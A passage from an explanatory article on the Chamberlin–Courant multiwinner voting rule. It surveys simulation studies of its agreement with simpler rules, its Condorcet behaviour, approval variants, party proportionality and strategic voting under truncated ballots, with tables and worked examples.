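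The pattern also depends on committee size. With ten seats on the disc, the Chamberlin–Courant winners form two distinct rings. Elkind and colleagues caution against applying their conclusions to very small committees. They also concede that a plane is a poor model of taste in films, because people often like several unrelated genres.

### How often simpler rules give the same result

If a committee includes all candidates but one, the Chamberlin–Courant rule is the same as the single non-transferable vote. Voters who rank the excluded candidate first are represented by their second choice, which lowers the total Borda score by one point per voter, and all other voters are represented by their first choice. The rule therefore leaves out the candidate with the fewest first choices. With one seat, it is the same as the Borda rule.

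In *The Chamberlin-Courant Rule and the k-Scoring Rules*, Diss, Kamwa and Tlidi (2018) calculated how often simpler rules elect the same committee as the Chamberlin–Courant rule for the sizes in between. They assumed that every possible tally of how many voters cast each ranking is equally likely. For four candidates, they found exact probabilities for an infinitely large electorate. For five and six candidates, they simulated a million elections with 100,000 voters each. The table shows the results.

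| Candidates | Seats | Single non-transferable vote | k-Borda | Bloc | Fewest last places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 72% | 57% | 45% | 32% |
| 5 | 2 | 52% | 51% | 47% | 22% |
| 5 | 3 | 65% | 42% | 25% | 18% |
| 6 | 2 | 39% | 47% | 44% | 16% |
| 6 | 3 | 44% | 33% | 23% | 10% |
| 6 | 4 | 60% | 32% | 16% | 12% |

As seats are added, the Chamberlin–Courant rule agrees more often with the single non-transferable vote and less often with k-Borda, which fits the two extreme cases. Ties make agreement less common in small electorates. With four voters, four candidates and two seats, the Chamberlin–Courant rule and the single non-transferable vote produce the same untied winning committee only 38% of the time.

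Counting first choices looks like a good substitute for the Chamberlin–Courant rule in these figures, but in the experiment on a plane, the single non-transferable vote, which counts only first choices, produced much less balanced committees. The number of candidates probably explains most of the difference. A first choice is a large part of the information in a ranking of four candidates, but with 200 candidates it leaves out how the voter ranks the other 199.

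### Condorcet committees

Diss and colleagues also tested how often the rule elects a *Condorcet committee*, in which every member beats every outsider in a head-to-head majority vote. Such a committee does not always exist. The next table shows how often each rule elects one when it exists, for six candidates and a large electorate.

| Seats | Chamberlin–Courant | k-Borda | Bloc | Single non-transferable vote |
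|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 52% | 82% | 54% | 36% |
| 3 | 38% | 82% | 57% | 34% |
| 4 | 36% | 84% | 53% | 33% |
| 5 | 47% | 85% | 52% | 47% |

One of their examples shows how far apart the two ideas can be. There are 22 voters and two seats:

- Four voters rank a b c d.
- Four rank a d c b.
- Four rank c b d a.
- Four rank b c d a.
- Six rank d b c a.

The Condorcet committee is {b, c}, because b and c each beat a by 14 votes to 8 and d by 12 to 10. But {b, c} has a total satisfaction of 48, the lowest of the six possible committees. The Chamberlin–Courant rule elects {a, b}, with 56. Candidate a loses to every other candidate because 14 voters rank a last, but the other eight rank a first and would lose a good representative without a.

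Diss and colleagues treat the low percentages as a weakness, since the rule often elects members whom a majority would replace. This is a fair complaint when the committee is a shortlist, but a much weaker one when the goal is representation, because a majority can fill every seat of a Condorcet committee. In the election with a 220/780 split, the Condorcet committee is {b, c}, which leaves the 220 voters without their candidate.

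### Three approval versions

In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) measured how often voting rules break axioms, not just whether they can. They simulated elections with 50 voters and five to seven candidates, for every possible number of seats. They drew 25,000 elections from each of 16 distributions, ranging from completely random ballots to identical ones, and another 25,000 from a mixture of all 16. They averaged violations over 13 axioms.

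All three Chamberlin–Courant versions in the study use approval ballots instead of Borda scores. Each voter approves her top k candidates, where k is the number of seats. The plain version is the exact approval rule, and the greedy version is the greedy rule for approval ballots. The lexicographic version breaks ties in favour of the committee that gives the most voters two approved members, then three, and so on. The table gives the share of seven-candidate elections in which each rule violated an axiom.

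| Rule | All 13 axioms, average | Condorcet committee | A seat for anyone with n/k first choices | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval Chamberlin–Courant, plain | 19.5% | 75.6% | 23.2% | 30.1% |
| Approval Chamberlin–Courant, greedy | 18.3% | 74.0% | 21.6% | 27.8% |
| Approval Chamberlin–Courant, lexicographic | 6.1% | 44.0% | 9.1% | 11.2% |
| Proportional approval voting | 4.3% | 30.8% | 6.8% | 9.1% |
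| Single transferable vote | 4.8% | 44.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| k-Borda | 2.1% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Random committee | 23.7% | 84.5% | 25.2% | 41.9% |

Ties are the main reason the plain version looks hardly better than a random committee. With seven candidates and four or more seats, each voter approves of at least four candidates, so every possible committee includes someone the voter approves of, and all committees tie. Caiata and colleagues give the candidates random names and break ties alphabetically, which amounts to choosing a committee at random. This affects three of the six committee sizes in the table. The lexicographic version changes only how ties are broken, and this removes more than two thirds of the violations.

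Ties also affect the measure of how different two rules' committees are, which runs from 0 for identical committees to 1 for the least possible overlap. A random committee differs from any other by 0.71 on average. The plain and greedy versions differ by almost as much, 0.67, although they pursue the same goal. Ties probably explain much of this difference, which Caiata and colleagues find odd. In the two-dimensional experiment, with Borda scores and 200 candidates, the greedy rule's committees were much more like the exact rule's. The lexicographic version differs from proportional approval voting by only 0.09 because it counts second and third members whenever everyone already has a first.

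None of the three versions ever violated justified representation, as the theory predicts. The averages are otherwise of little use for choosing a rule. Seven of the 13 axioms favor individually popular candidates, so k-Borda does well and rules designed for diversity do badly.

The rates also depend on how united the voters are. Some simulated electorates contain huge solid coalitions because everyone casts the same ballot or agrees on which candidates belong to the better half. Real voters are less united. *Proportionality in Practice* (2025) reports that in 27.5% of a set of Scottish local elections, every possible committee satisfies Dummett's condition on solid coalitions. Many Scottish voters rank only some of the candidates, but artificially filling in the missing ranks lowered this figure only to 21.8%, so even with complete rankings, voters seldom form coalitions large enough to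 claim many seats.

### Seats for parties

Boratyn and Stolicki avoid the search for solid coalitions by assigning every candidate to a party. They call a result *allocation proportional* if each party's share of the seats equals its candidates' share of all the points on the ballots. They apply this definition to OWA-based ("ordered weighted averaging") rules, which give fixed weights to each voter's highest-ranked committee member, second-highest and so on. These rules include Chamberlin–Courant, Harmonic Borda and k-Borda.

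In one of their examples, ten voters fill three seats, and two parties run two candidates each. Party A's candidates receive 34 of the 60 Borda points (57%) and win two of the three seats (67%) under both the Chamberlin–Courant rule and Harmonic Borda, so the party is slightly overrepresented.

The main simulations have three to ten parties and districts with one to 24 seats. Each district has 1,024 voters, and every party nominates as many candidates as there are seats. Boratyn and Stolicki ran 256 experiments for each combination, with at least 32 districts per experiment. They focus on voters and candidates positioned on a line or a plane, where candidates cluster around their party and voters in the same district lean in the same direction.

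With many parties, the Chamberlin–Courant rule was almost as proportional as the best rule, a form of proportional approval voting in which each voter approves of her top k candidates. Harmonic Borda's proportionality varied more. When there were few parties, positioned on a plane, it could be even less proportional than Bloc, though it was always more proportional than k-Borda, which strongly favoured large parties.

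The Chamberlin–Courant rule became more proportional as districts grew, but only up to a size that depended on the number of parties. Beyond that size, it could quickly become less proportional. Boratyn and Stolicki are inconsistent about which parties benefit. In their summary of results, they write that the rule can strongly favour small parties when committees are large and there are few parties, but in their discussion they describe seats becoming more concentrated, which would favour large parties. A bias towards small parties would be easier to explain, since a second member from the same party often adds little to a voter's satisfaction.

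A share of Borda points is also a questionable measure of what a party deserves. Suppose two parties nominate ten candidates each for ten seats, and 90% of voters rank all of party A's candidates above all of party B's, while the rest do the opposite. Party A receives only 71% of the points, because its supporters also give points to most of party B's candidates. By this measure, seven seats for party A would be closer to proportional than nine. The comparison between the Chamberlin–Courant rule, Harmonic Borda and k-Borda is still fair, because all three use the same points. Comparisons with proportional approval voting are less reliable, because Boratyn and Stolicki judge that rule by shares of approvals.

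### Ballots that stop early

Real voters often rank only some of the candidates, whereas simulated voters rank them all. Scottish local elections allow partial rankings, and *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) draws on almost 5.5 million ballots from 1,070 of these elections. Applying the Chamberlin–Courant rule to partial rankings requires a score for the candidates a voter leaves out.

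*Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (Lieberman and Jones, 2026) studies how incomplete ballots affect voters' incentives and compares two ways to score them. *Pessimistic scoring* gives unranked candidates 0 points. *Optimistic scoring* gives each of them the points for the next free position, so if a voter ranks two of five candidates, the other three get 2 points each. An earlier paper, *New fairness criteria for truncated ballots in multi-winner ranked-choice elections* (Graham-Squire, Jones and McCune, 2024), studied how incomplete ballots affect representation.

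Suppose five voters fill two seats from five candidates:

- v1 likes a best and b second, and has no opinion on the others.
- v2 and v3 rank c d e a b.
- v4 and v5 rank b a c d e.

The result depends on v1, and only {a, c} and {b, c} can win.

| v1's ballot | Pessimistic: {a, c} | Pessimistic: {b, c} | Optimistic: {a, c} | Optimistic: {b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b (honest) | 18 | **19** | 18 | **19** |
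| a | **18** | 16 | 18 | **19** |
| a d e | **18** | 16 | **18** | 17 |

If v1 votes honestly, {b, c} wins and she gets her second choice. Under pessimistic scoring, she can leave b off her ballot, which takes away the 3 points she was giving {b, c}. Then {a, c} wins and she gets her first choice. Under optimistic scoring, leaving b off changes nothing, because b still gets the 3 points for second place. But she can rank d and e below a, although she has no opinion on them. Then b and c get only 1 point each from her, and {a, c} wins.

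Requiring complete ballots would not prevent this. If v1 ranks a d e b c, {a, c} wins under either scoring method. An approval voter who wants just one acceptable member has no such opportunity.

Lieberman and Jones define six axioms to describe these and similar strategies.

| Axiom | Chamberlin–Courant, pessimistic | Chamberlin–Courant, optimistic | Monroe, either | Single transferable vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
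| Adding names at the end never harms a candidate ranked above them | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adding names at the end never helps a candidate ranked above them | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Reordering lower names never harms a candidate ranked above them | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reordering lower names never helps a candidate ranked above them | No | No | No | Yes |
| No voter's representative is a member she ranks below another member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
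| No voter gains by swapping her favourite with another candidate | No | No | No | No |

The fifth axiom is different for the single transferable vote. If part of a ballot helps elect a candidate, part of it must also have gone to every elected candidate the voter ranked higher.

The first two rows follow from how the scores work. If a committee includes somebody already on the ballot, adding names at the end doesn't change the voter's representative, so it affects only committees with nobody on the original ballot. Under pessimistic scoring, these committees start at 0 points and can only gain, which can harm the voter's favourites. Under optimistic scoring, they start as high as possible and can only lose points, which can help the favourites.

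The last row concerns a more drastic strategy. In an example with 19 voters, five candidates and two seats, {d, e} beats {c, d} by 68 points to 67. One voter ranks the candidates a b c d e, so her representative is d, her fourth choice. If she swaps a and c on her ballot, {c, d} gains 2 points and wins, and her representative is c, her third choice. Ranking her favourite third does not hurt her because a had no chance of winning.

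Lieberman and Jones do not recommend either scoring method in general. They suggest that the second axiom, which favours pessimistic scoring, matters more when voters do not know all the candidates, since honest voters will then submit short ballots and dishonest ones could gain by adding names. For a jury of critics who know every candidate, the first axiom, which favours optimistic scoring, matters more because ranking many candidates should not hurt a critic's favourites.

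They prove that these strategies can work but do not measure how often they would succeed in real elections. One voter can seldom change the result alone. By changing her ballot, she can raise one committee's total by at most m − 1 points and lower another's by at most the same amount, so the gap between them changes by at most 2/n of the highest possible total. In the median Scottish election, with 4,863 voters, this is 0.04%. A party with hundreds of loyal supporters could change the gap far more, and under pessimistic scoring it would only have to tell them to rank its own candidates and no others.
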